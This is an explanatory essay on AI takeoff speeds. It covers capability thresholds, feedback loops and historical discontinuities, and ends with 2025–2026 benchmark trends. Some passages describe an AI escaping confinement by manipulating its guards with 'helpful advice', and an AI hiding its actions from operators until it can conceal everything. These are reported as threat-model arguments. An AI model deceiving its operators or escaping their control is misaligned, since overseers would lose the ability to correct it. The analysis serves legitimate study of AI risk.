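# Could AI progress change suddenly and irreversibly? Thresholds, feedback loops and emergent behaviour

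## What is claimed, and what abrupt and irreversible mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines, now mostly computer programs, that do work that used to need human thought, such as translating, programming and proving theorems. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and economists have argued that progress in AI could change its pace or character within a short time, and that people could not then go back to how things were before. Popular writers call this event the singularity. Researchers more often speak of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and much of their disagreement is about how long that period would last.

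### Good's machine and Vinge's networks

Nearly all later versions of the argument start from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be what he called an intelligence explosion. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and wrote that people would need to invent nothing more after the first, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

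This contains two claims, and one could hold without the other. One is that there is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a small further gain has a disproportionate effect. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good accepted the economic point but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Good (1962) had already argued similarly that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton or better. Good had no evidence for this threshold beyond his own sense of what was likely.

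The other claim is about a feedback loop, which needs much less than ultraintelligence to start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had set the threshold at a machine "good enough" to design a better one, even if it was hopeless at law or poetry. Neither version specifies a rate of improvement. If one round of design takes ten years, the explosion runs over centuries, and if each improvement is half the size of the one before, the machines never get past a ceiling. Good also expected a weaker loop that included people to start earlier. He thought that until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in close partnership, and that the feats of such partnerships by about 1980 would bring in large grants for more.

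Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) accepted Good's runaway and listed four ways it could begin. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up". The link between user and computer might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The network route differs from anything in Good because nobody sets out to build an intelligent machine. Vinge thought the internet was progressing fastest of all the projects he discussed and might reach the singularity first. He did not explain how a network would wake up, observing only that connections, storage and speed were all growing together. Even in a laboratory, he expected the decisive step to surprise the researchers, who would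 have been adjusting settings on a model that had never done anything like it before.

On speed Vinge argued by analogy. Natural selection tries out a design by letting animals live or die. People can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster again would open a gap of the same sort between themselves and people, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (Good, in a passage that Vinge quotes, had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century.)

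Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If single neurons compute far more than most people suppose, computers in 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would develop superhuman intelligence. Good's loop would not start, because it depends on machines taking over the design work.

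### How AI systems improve, and how people measure it

The guess about neural circuitry was a good one. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers feed it examples, mostly text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust each number slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network predicts well and can also do much else. Further training then rewards it for answers that people or automatic checkers approve.

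Developers improve AI models using compute, algorithms, data and experiments. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train and run a model. Algorithms are the methods for training and using it, and better ones reach the same ability with less compute. Data are the examples it is trained on, a growing share of which other models have written. Researchers find better algorithms through experiments: they try a change on a small model, check whether it helps, and try it again on a larger one. These experiments require chips and time as well as ideas. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, put the training of a new leading model at about three months. Much of the labour in AI development is thinking and programming, and AI systems can take over some of it, which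 is the modern form of Good's loop.

The most common measure of AI progress is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Every model scores near zero while the tasks are too hard, then scores climb steeply as models reach the right level, and finally they flatten out near 100 per cent. A steep climb may therefore reflect only the level of difficulty chosen for the test.

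Researchers have built two measures that avoid some of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. So a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself works. The research institute Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as a chess rating allows for the strength of opponents, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Because the scale has no natural zero, a model at 150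 is not "a quarter better" than one at 120, though a gain of ten points can be compared with another gain of ten points.

### Three kinds of abruptness

Suppose some measure of AI has doubled every year and now stands at 8. If it reaches 64 next year instead of 16, then goes back to doubling yearly, that is a jump in level. Progress stays permanently ahead of the old schedule but is no faster than before. If the measure instead starts doubling every three months and keeps doing so, that is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If each doubling takes half as long as the last (a year, then six months, then three), that is a change of regime. The rule of growth has changed, because the rate now depends on the level already reached. If nothing interrupts this growth, the measure passes every finite number within two years, a pattern called singular growth. Steady exponential growth is not abrupt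 in any of these senses, although Vinge called what he feared "exponential runaway".

A change in what drives AI progress can be invisible when it happens. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows this with a simple model. Let A be the level of AI, I the fixed intelligence of the human engineers, and k a constant. While people do the engineering, A grows exponentially, at the rate k × I × A. Once A reaches I, AI does the engineering and the rate becomes k × A × A. At the handover A equals I, so the two formulas give the same rate, and neither the level of AI nor its growth rate jumps. The curve departs from its earlier exponential path only afterwards. Kendiukhov also points out that if "singularity" means only the moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence, growth up to that point could be linear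 or even slower.

Jumps in level have a standard yardstick. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on how AI may develop, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. It sizes the discontinuity by the number of years the earlier rate would have needed to achieve as much. The answer depends heavily on how the earlier rate is modelled, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally assumes either linear or exponential growth. If the measure that went 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 64 was growing exponentially, it doubled three times in the last year instead of once, so the jump is worth two years. If the earlier trend is instead a straight line through the first four values, the same jump is worth 23 years.

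Technology sometimes advances in large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events that each brought a robust gain of more than a century's progress on some interesting measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones. The list doesn't show how common such events are, because the investigators went looking for them, and AI Impacts calls the base rate across all technologies extremely low. A jump also need not lead to further rapid progress. When the steamship *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, it was several times the size of any earlier ship, and shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass it.

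The best-known test for a rise in the growth rate is an economic one that the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2018. As quoted by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, it counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now grows at about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is several times faster than any growth the modern world economy has sustained.

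Kokotajlo then checked whether world output had ever grown faster than this definition of slow allows, by doubling in n years without having earlier doubled in 4n years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The data for such remote times are sparse. Perhaps more strikingly, the Industrial Revolution does not qualify.

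*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a weakness in Christiano's test. AI could advance steadily for years and barely affect world output until it was close to transforming it, because the part of the economy that AI drives starts out so small. For example, if that part grew tenfold every year, with no acceleration, while everything else grew at 3 per cent, world output would double in the year after the AI part reached about 11 per cent of the total. Output would have risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so this would count as a fast takeoff. If the AI part grew threefold a year instead, the economy would complete a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would count as slow. The result therefore depends partly on how fast a small sector grows, and may have little to do with whether AI research ever sped up suddenly.

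Other writers define takeoff speed by how long it takes. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. If world output doubled in four years, then doubled again in one, and AI then went far beyond human level, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

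Partly for this reason, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* records, the debate has moved from whether progress will be fast or slow to whether it will be continuous or discontinuous. Christiano's version of continuity is that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He expects a gap of years between them, but continuity does not require a gap that long. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference between continuous and slow with the side of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than its neighbour a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

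Forethought separates two more things that the word "fast" runs together. Suddenness is how long AI research takes to pass from being driven by people to being driven by AI. The initial speed-up is how much faster progress goes at the end of that passage than at the beginning. To date the passage, the note uses elasticities, the percentage by which the pace of progress rises for a one per cent increase in some input. It begins when the elasticity for AI workers first exceeds a tenth of that for human workers, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. (Read literally, it ends while an extra one per cent of people still does slightly more good than an extra one per cent of AI. Forethought admits that the cut-off points are arbitrary.)

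The time between those points could be anything from months to decades, and progress could end up twice as fast or a hundred times as fast. The change could therefore be sudden but small, such as a six-month handover that doubles the pace, or gradual but large, such as a thirty-year handover that multiplies it by fifty. Delays in putting improvements to use limit how sudden the change can be. Better software can feed back into research within months or less, but a better chip design needs many months to reach the factory and then the data centre, and a new chip factory takes years to build. For software, Forethought cites estimates of an initial speed-up of 2 to 20 times, which it calls very speculative.

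### The cost of going back

A change is irreversible to the extent that restoring the earlier state would require more money, time or harm than anyone able to restore it could or would accept. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a change may become harder to reverse while people hesitate. It also depends on what someone wants back, because a company's old software, a profession's lost skill and a government's authority differ greatly in how hard they are to recover.

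Physicists use the term hysteresis for the property of a system that does not return to its old state when the cause of a change goes away. For example, a bar of hard steel inside a coil of wire becomes a magnet when a current passes through the coil, and it stays magnetized when the current is switched off. Removing the magnetism takes a strong enough current in the opposite direction. Two bars in the same coil with no current flowing may therefore differ completely, because one was magnetized earlier. Soft iron loses nearly all its magnetism as soon as the current stops, so the amount of hysteresis depends on the material and has to be measured. Hysteresis does not require a sudden change, and it occurs even if the current is increased very slowly.

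Writers on the singularity have tended to conflate irreversibility and abruptness. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of the event share three ingredients, acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and compared discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outside observers cannot see past and that nothing can cross back over. The comparison illustrates irreversibility well but suddenness poorly, since according to general relativity a traveller falling through the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing at the moment of crossing.

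Vinge gave two reasons for thinking that nobody could prevent or undo the singularity. The first is that every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business, war and even art that a country which bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The second is that confinement would fail once the singularity had happened, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would, given years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free. Neither argument requires progress to be abrupt. Competition would have the same effect if progress were slow, and the prisoner's advantage depends on a large gap in speed of thought, even if that gap had taken a century to open.

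Abrupt changes can be reversible or irreversible, and so can gradual ones. In August 2003 a power grid failure cut off tens of millions of people in the north-eastern United States and Canada within minutes. This was abrupt but reversible, since most of them had electricity again within two days. The thinning of the ozone layer was gradual and, with effort, reversible. It happened over decades as industry released gases that destroy ozone, and the layer has slowly begun to recover since governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. The death of a language can be gradual and irreversible. Over several generations, parents in one household after another stop speaking it to their children, and if nobody has recorded it, it cannot be revived. The asteroid strike in what is now Mexico 66 million years ago was abrupt, and the extinction of the large dinosaurs that followed was irreversible.

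AI could bring some changes that are abrupt but reversible and others that are gradual but hard to reverse. For example, a new training method might raise a test score in one release by as much as ten years of earlier progress had, and the company might withdraw the model the next day. Firms might also hand their bookkeeping to software steadily over twenty years, then find that none of their staff could do it by hand.

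Three mechanisms could make AI progress change abruptly, irreversibly or both, according to their proponents. First, AI may reach a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a small further gain has a disproportionate effect. Good supposed this would happen with the first machine able to design a better one. Second, a feedback loop may strengthen itself, either because better AI makes AI research more productive or because people who delegate to AI lose the skill to manage without it and delegate more. Third, a model, or many models together, may develop behaviour that no designer specified or intended, as Vinge imagined computer networks doing.

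## Capability thresholds and whether crossing one causes a jump

A capability threshold can arise in two ways. First, AI may lack one ability that many others depend on, so that gaining it makes many things possible at once. This could come as a surprise, because little would have worked well beforehand. Second, AI may take over a process task by task until people do only one small part, which then limits the speed of the whole process. Automating that last part requires no surprising ability, and simple arithmetic shows its effect.

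### The last human task

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days. If machines do half of the work almost instantly, the project takes 50 days, a twofold speed-up. If they do 90 per cent, it takes ten days, and if they do 99 per cent, it takes one. The speed-up equals 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent on work that machines now do. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run in sequence.

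Steady automation therefore speeds up research very unevenly. If machines take over one more percentage point of the original work each month, research goes twice as fast after 50 months, ten times as fast after 90, and a hundred times as fast only nine months later.

According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. If the share rose evenly and the whole economy obeyed Amdahl's law, the speed-up would start at 1.25, reach 10 after about 31 months, and reach 100 only four months later.

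Real machines take time too. If they work s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which cannot exceed s.

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up if machines are instant | Speed-up if machines are 20 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 |

With the slower machines, automating the last hundredth of the work raises the speed only from 16.8 to 20 times the original, so there is little late surge. Any other step that can't be sped up also limits the overall speed. If a tenth of the time in AI research is spent waiting for experiments to run, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however clever the AI. The formula also assumes that the list of tasks stays fixed. In practice, a team might drop a slow human step or accept a worse machine version of it, and the speed-up would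 then come earlier and more gradually.

This kind of surge comes with a warning, however large it becomes, because research speeds up tenfold before it speeds up a hundredfold.

### A missing ability

The argument about a missing ability implies that there would be no such warning. Good gave an early version in 1959, in a passage that Shah, Irpan and colleagues quote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to make advanced AI safe. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". In that case, there would be only a very short time between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

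The full argument has four premises:

1. The ability is worth little below a certain level and a great deal above it.
2. AI crosses that level quickly.
3. No weaker version of AI pays off first.
4. Once AI is above the level, nothing else limits progress.

If the second premise is false, the change may be large but will be slow. If the third is false, weaker systems will already have changed the world a good deal, so the step up from there will be smaller. If the fourth is false, progress will run into another obstacle soon after clearing this one.

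Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recently restated the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer is "Probably". They illustrate the first premise with nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction keeps growing. Adding a little uranium moves the average smoothly past one without changing the individual collisions.

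Their evidence that intelligence has such a threshold is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two brains have the same main parts. The human brain is three or four times as large, with some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but it has no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet people have gone to the moon and chimpanzees have done nothing similar. Yudkowsky had drawn this inference years earlier, in a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*. He wrote that the gap "lightly suggests" a threshold within general intelligence, and compared crossing it to a machine getting its last gear and becoming far more powerful.

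Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which final change caused the jump in human abilities. It may have been language or abstract concepts, or several factors may each have had to be good enough before they worked together. If several were needed, AI could be ahead of our ancestors in most respects but held back by a single weakness, such as poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning. They also concede that the comparison with humans is weak in one respect, because language and science may have been thresholds for humans but need not be for AI models, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

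On the second premise, they observe that AI models grow much faster than brains did. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in four years. At that average rate, models take less than ten months to grow by the factor that separates a chimpanzee's brain from a human's. If size has the same effect on neural networks as it had on brains, AI would cross the threshold quickly.

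Crossing a threshold is not necessarily irreversible. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, passed the threshold that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and Enrico Fermi's team shut it down the same afternoon by pushing the control rods back in. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superhuman AI would end humanity, which nobody could undo, but they write that this follows if AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. In their view, thresholds matter because they leave less time to act.

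### Walsh on human level

Many writers have put the threshold at human level. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that machines would probably match people only briefly before surpassing them. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Walsh objected that human intelligence varies widely, and that such predictions don't specify whether a machine has to pass, for example, the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Walsh also thinks the history of science should make people suspicious of any theory that gives them a special place, since Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin showed how little people differ from apes.

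Some defenders reply that human level is special because only humans can build things that amplify their own intelligence. Walsh considers this circular because it assumes what the defenders set out to prove, that people are clever enough to design a machine that can start a runaway.

Walsh grants that some level of intelligence might still be a tipping point. His objection therefore defeats the claim that the threshold lies at human level, but not the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that nobody knows where it is. Their view is very hard to refute, however, because each time a more capable model arrives and nothing dramatic follows, its defenders can say the threshold is higher. It also gives little help in predicting when anything will happen.

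### Christiano on weaker versions

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the source of the economic test described earlier, argues against the third premise. Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage in a long exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much, with nearly as much economic growth and military power. He therefore expects radical change before AI crosses the threshold. For example, if someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone else to raise half as much for an AI that could "merely radically transform" it.

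Yudkowsky accepts the first step but thinks it proves very little, since the Chicago reactor was also almost critical an hour before it became critical. He rejects the second step, because a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not perform 95 per cent as well. He thinks AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. He also challenges his opponents to name a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, contained nearly all its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. An AI's circumstances may create thresholds too. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, but it might act once it could hide everything.

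The Bitcoin example is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because people want to use the currency that others already use. A currency with only a small technical advantage can therefore take nearly the whole market. People don't need to use the same AI model as each other, and several companies sell competing models.

Good's version of the third premise has not held up. Companies now pay for models that write software and answer customers, although no machine can yet do all that he expected of an ultraintelligent one. Either AI can be useful below the critical size, or today's models are already close to it. This does not settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, since Yudkowsky never denied that weaker AI could make money. He argued that law and bureaucracy would stop it from doubling the world economy in four years. In 2021 he wrote that researchers could already design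 a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Amdahl's law applies here too. If design takes one per cent of the time, even an AI that designs vaccines instantly shortens the whole process by only one per cent.

Christiano also responds to the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, so they are nearly useless as scientists. A process that improves smoothly on the measure it optimises can still produce sudden jumps on other measures. AI developers aim for usefulness, so progress in usefulness should be much smoother.

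Yudkowsky replies that natural selection didn't reward science in humans either. It favoured people who could chip flint and outwit their rivals, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations. Since selection adds only a few genes at a time, some fairly small change to an ape's brain must make it capable in many new fields at once. Even if Christiano's explanation is right, that change still exists, and AI developers could come across it too.

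Both can be right about this, because the answer depends on whether developers would find the change early. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant thinks such changes probably existed and asks why we should expect human engineers to miss them. Engineers who look for every easy improvement would add general reasoning while their systems were still weak in other ways, and its benefits would grow as the rest of the system improved. Christiano expects this. Yudkowsky calls it "very plausibly true" that general ability will first appear in a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. He doubts that developers who then gave the same design a hundred times as much compute would need five years to get anywhere interesting.

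That leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about how long a weak but general system would stay weak. The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle it, because engineers can make an AI system a hundred times larger, which nobody could do with chimpanzees' brains. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's answer, reaches a similar conclusion. Its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and noted that even the continuous takeoff Christiano describes is much faster than anything in mainstream views.

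### What could hold AI back afterwards

Yudkowsky's account of what happens after AI crosses a capability threshold depends largely on hardware. Once researchers have a working general design, they can make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and it can run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a brain does. It would then have more brainpower than its designers put into creating it.

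Walsh gives several reasons to doubt the fourth premise. Speed is not enough, he writes, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving how one learns tasks. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved their learning methods, which people still had to work on. He also cites the "complexity brake", an argument by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. The problems may therefore become harder faster than AI becomes better at solving them.

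The dog example is a good answer to the claim about speed, but the comparison with chimpanzees supports the claim about size, which the example doesn't answer well. Walsh's point about learning methods is weaker than it was, because AI models now write much of the software used in AI research. Later sections discuss how much this speeds up the research.

Shah and colleagues make a more general argument. AI developers work on many subproblems at once. If the solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, so a lucky breakthrough on one subproblem makes little difference. If each solution is useless without the others, a breakthrough on one subproblem only leads researchers to the next unsolved one.

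The second case has the same structure as Yudkowsky and Soares's missing piece. When every ability depends on the others, the weakest one limits the whole system, and improving it helps only until the second weakest becomes the limit. The size of the jump is therefore the gap between the two. It would be large if memory alone were far behind, but small if several abilities were about equally far behind. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, for all anyone knows, any of a dozen factors might be the missing piece. If AI lacks several of them, a smaller jump is more likely.

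### Common thresholds and rare jumps

Google DeepMind's safety plans rest partly on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect general AI ability to rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to these inputs. The assumption does not cover calendar time. If AI reaches expert level at AI research, the amount of research effort could itself rise sharply, and there is "a significant chance" that ability would then increase greatly in a short time, even though its relationship to the inputs had not changed.

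The assumption allows for some jumps in ability, as long as they are rare enough to deal with one at a time, each affects only a narrow skill, and none takes a model straight from complete inability to reliable success. It is useful because, if ability rises smoothly, developers can test their safety measures on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without protecting against every imaginable machine at once.

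The evidence comes mostly from language models up to early 2025. Owen (2024), whom they cite, forecast overall scores on large collections of tests for models with ten times the compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models that had used a twentieth of the compute. Single tasks were less predictable. Even so, Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. The two they describe are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test that its designers had chosen to trip up language models. Each step involved roughly ten times as much compute or more, so a model of intermediate size might have scored somewhere in between. (Some sudden rises also come from the way a test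 is scored, which is a subject for the section on emergent behaviour.)

Shah and colleagues accept that thresholds exist and are "not uncommon". Writing out reasoning step by step, for instance, improves a model's answers only if the model is large enough. But scores rise smoothly as models grow, both with and without this technique. The threshold is the model size at which the technique starts to give better scores, so a developer who always uses the better method sees scores start to rise faster there, but not jump. Shah and colleagues reason that other technologies also have thresholds but seldom make sudden jumps in progress, so AI's thresholds will probably have little effect.

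This claim is hard to test when progress is measured against inputs. Companies seldom publish how much compute and labour a new model took, so an outsider who sees a sudden rise can't tell whether the inputs rose with it. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten made a related complaint about Go. Progress may well have been smooth inside DeepMind between 2014 and 2018, but everyone else had watched computers play Go for decades and saw a sudden leap. In hindsight, it is always possible to find a measure, group or period for which progress follows a straight line, but people outside the laboratory got no warning from it at the time.

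### How often technologies have jumped

Shah and colleagues base their claim that jumps are rare largely on the AI Impacts study described earlier. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, drawing on Facebook and Quora questions, a cash bounty, conversations and image searches for steep graphs. It kept the cases for which it could find data, which left 38 trends in about 21 areas. For each new record, it calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. It counted any result above ten years as a discontinuity and any above a hundred as a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if it judged that the 
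record broke clearly with a well-established trend.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity, and AI Impacts counted 88 in all. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. The 14 fell in 12 of the trends, or 32 per cent. That percentage is almost certainly too high, because the investigators looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. They also examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which is a smaller bias in the other direction. AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound.

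The study is weaker evidence that large discontinuities are rare than one might expect. Grace (2020), one of the investigators, writes in her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, that the results made her think large discontinuities more common than she had before, though still not very common. Her averages also imply quite different chances depending on whether they are taken per year or per data point. A trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years on average, but 1.4 per cent of all new data points were discontinuities of this kind. In a field that set ten records a year, the first average implies a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year and the second about 13 per cent. AI sets records often, so the choice of unit matters, and the study doesn't show which is right.

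Several of the ten events behind the large, robust discontinuities involved a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross the Atlantic and so did not affect the record for the fastest crossing. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually over the next 16 years. In 1919 a modified bomber had enough range to cross, and it did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. All the accumulated gains in speed entered the record on one day. AI Impacts estimates that the jump in how fast a military load could cross the ocean was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

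This supports the first premise of the threshold argument and counts against the third. Range was the missing ability, and gaining it made years of other progress count all at once. But aeroplanes had been useful for shorter trips well before 1919, and anyone who followed their range and speed could have predicted the jump. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, which cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must be very fast to travel that far, so people could have forecast the jump from the trend in rocket speeds.

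Jumps also occurred mostly in narrow measures. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The investigators found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of destruction, but their data were poor.

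The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that faster progress often follows a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic more than doubled the highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance, and the record then rose about 14 times as fast as before. By contrast, Egyptian pyramid builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

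AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either. The trends were the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a year of progress is a much larger change in a fast-moving field. Grace mentions a chess result four years ahead of its trend, which falls short of the ten-year threshold. If a measure doubles every four months, a result four years ahead of trend is about 4,000 times the expected value.

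### AI's record in 2025 and 2026

Scores on single tests have recently risen very steeply. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve every puzzle. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released. *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.2 per cent for the Anthropic model of that name. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7 per cent for Astra.

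Even the last of these steps is small by the AI Impacts method. Between March and July the record rose by about 7.5 points a month, so Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken a little over four months at the same rate. They took about six weeks, so Astra was roughly three months early. The calculation rests on only two earlier data points, the fewest that AI Impacts accepts. It shows that the record can rise extremely fast without any one model being far ahead of the earlier trend.

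FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows a similar rise over a longer period. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports a best score of about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025 and 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43. Both tests also began with problems that nearly every model failed, so a steep climb at some point is unsurprising.

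Broad measures have risen more evenly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. At that rate, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would have taken 14 to 15 months, and they took about 13. GPT-6 Astra was therefore less than two months ahead of the trend on this index, even though it went from a third to nearly two thirds of the way up ARC-AGI-3's scale.

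That comparison is evidence against a recent crossing of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If a model gained a missing ability that unlocked many others, its scores would rise on many tests at once, and the index would jump. An average over many tests can easily hide a leap in just one skill, though.

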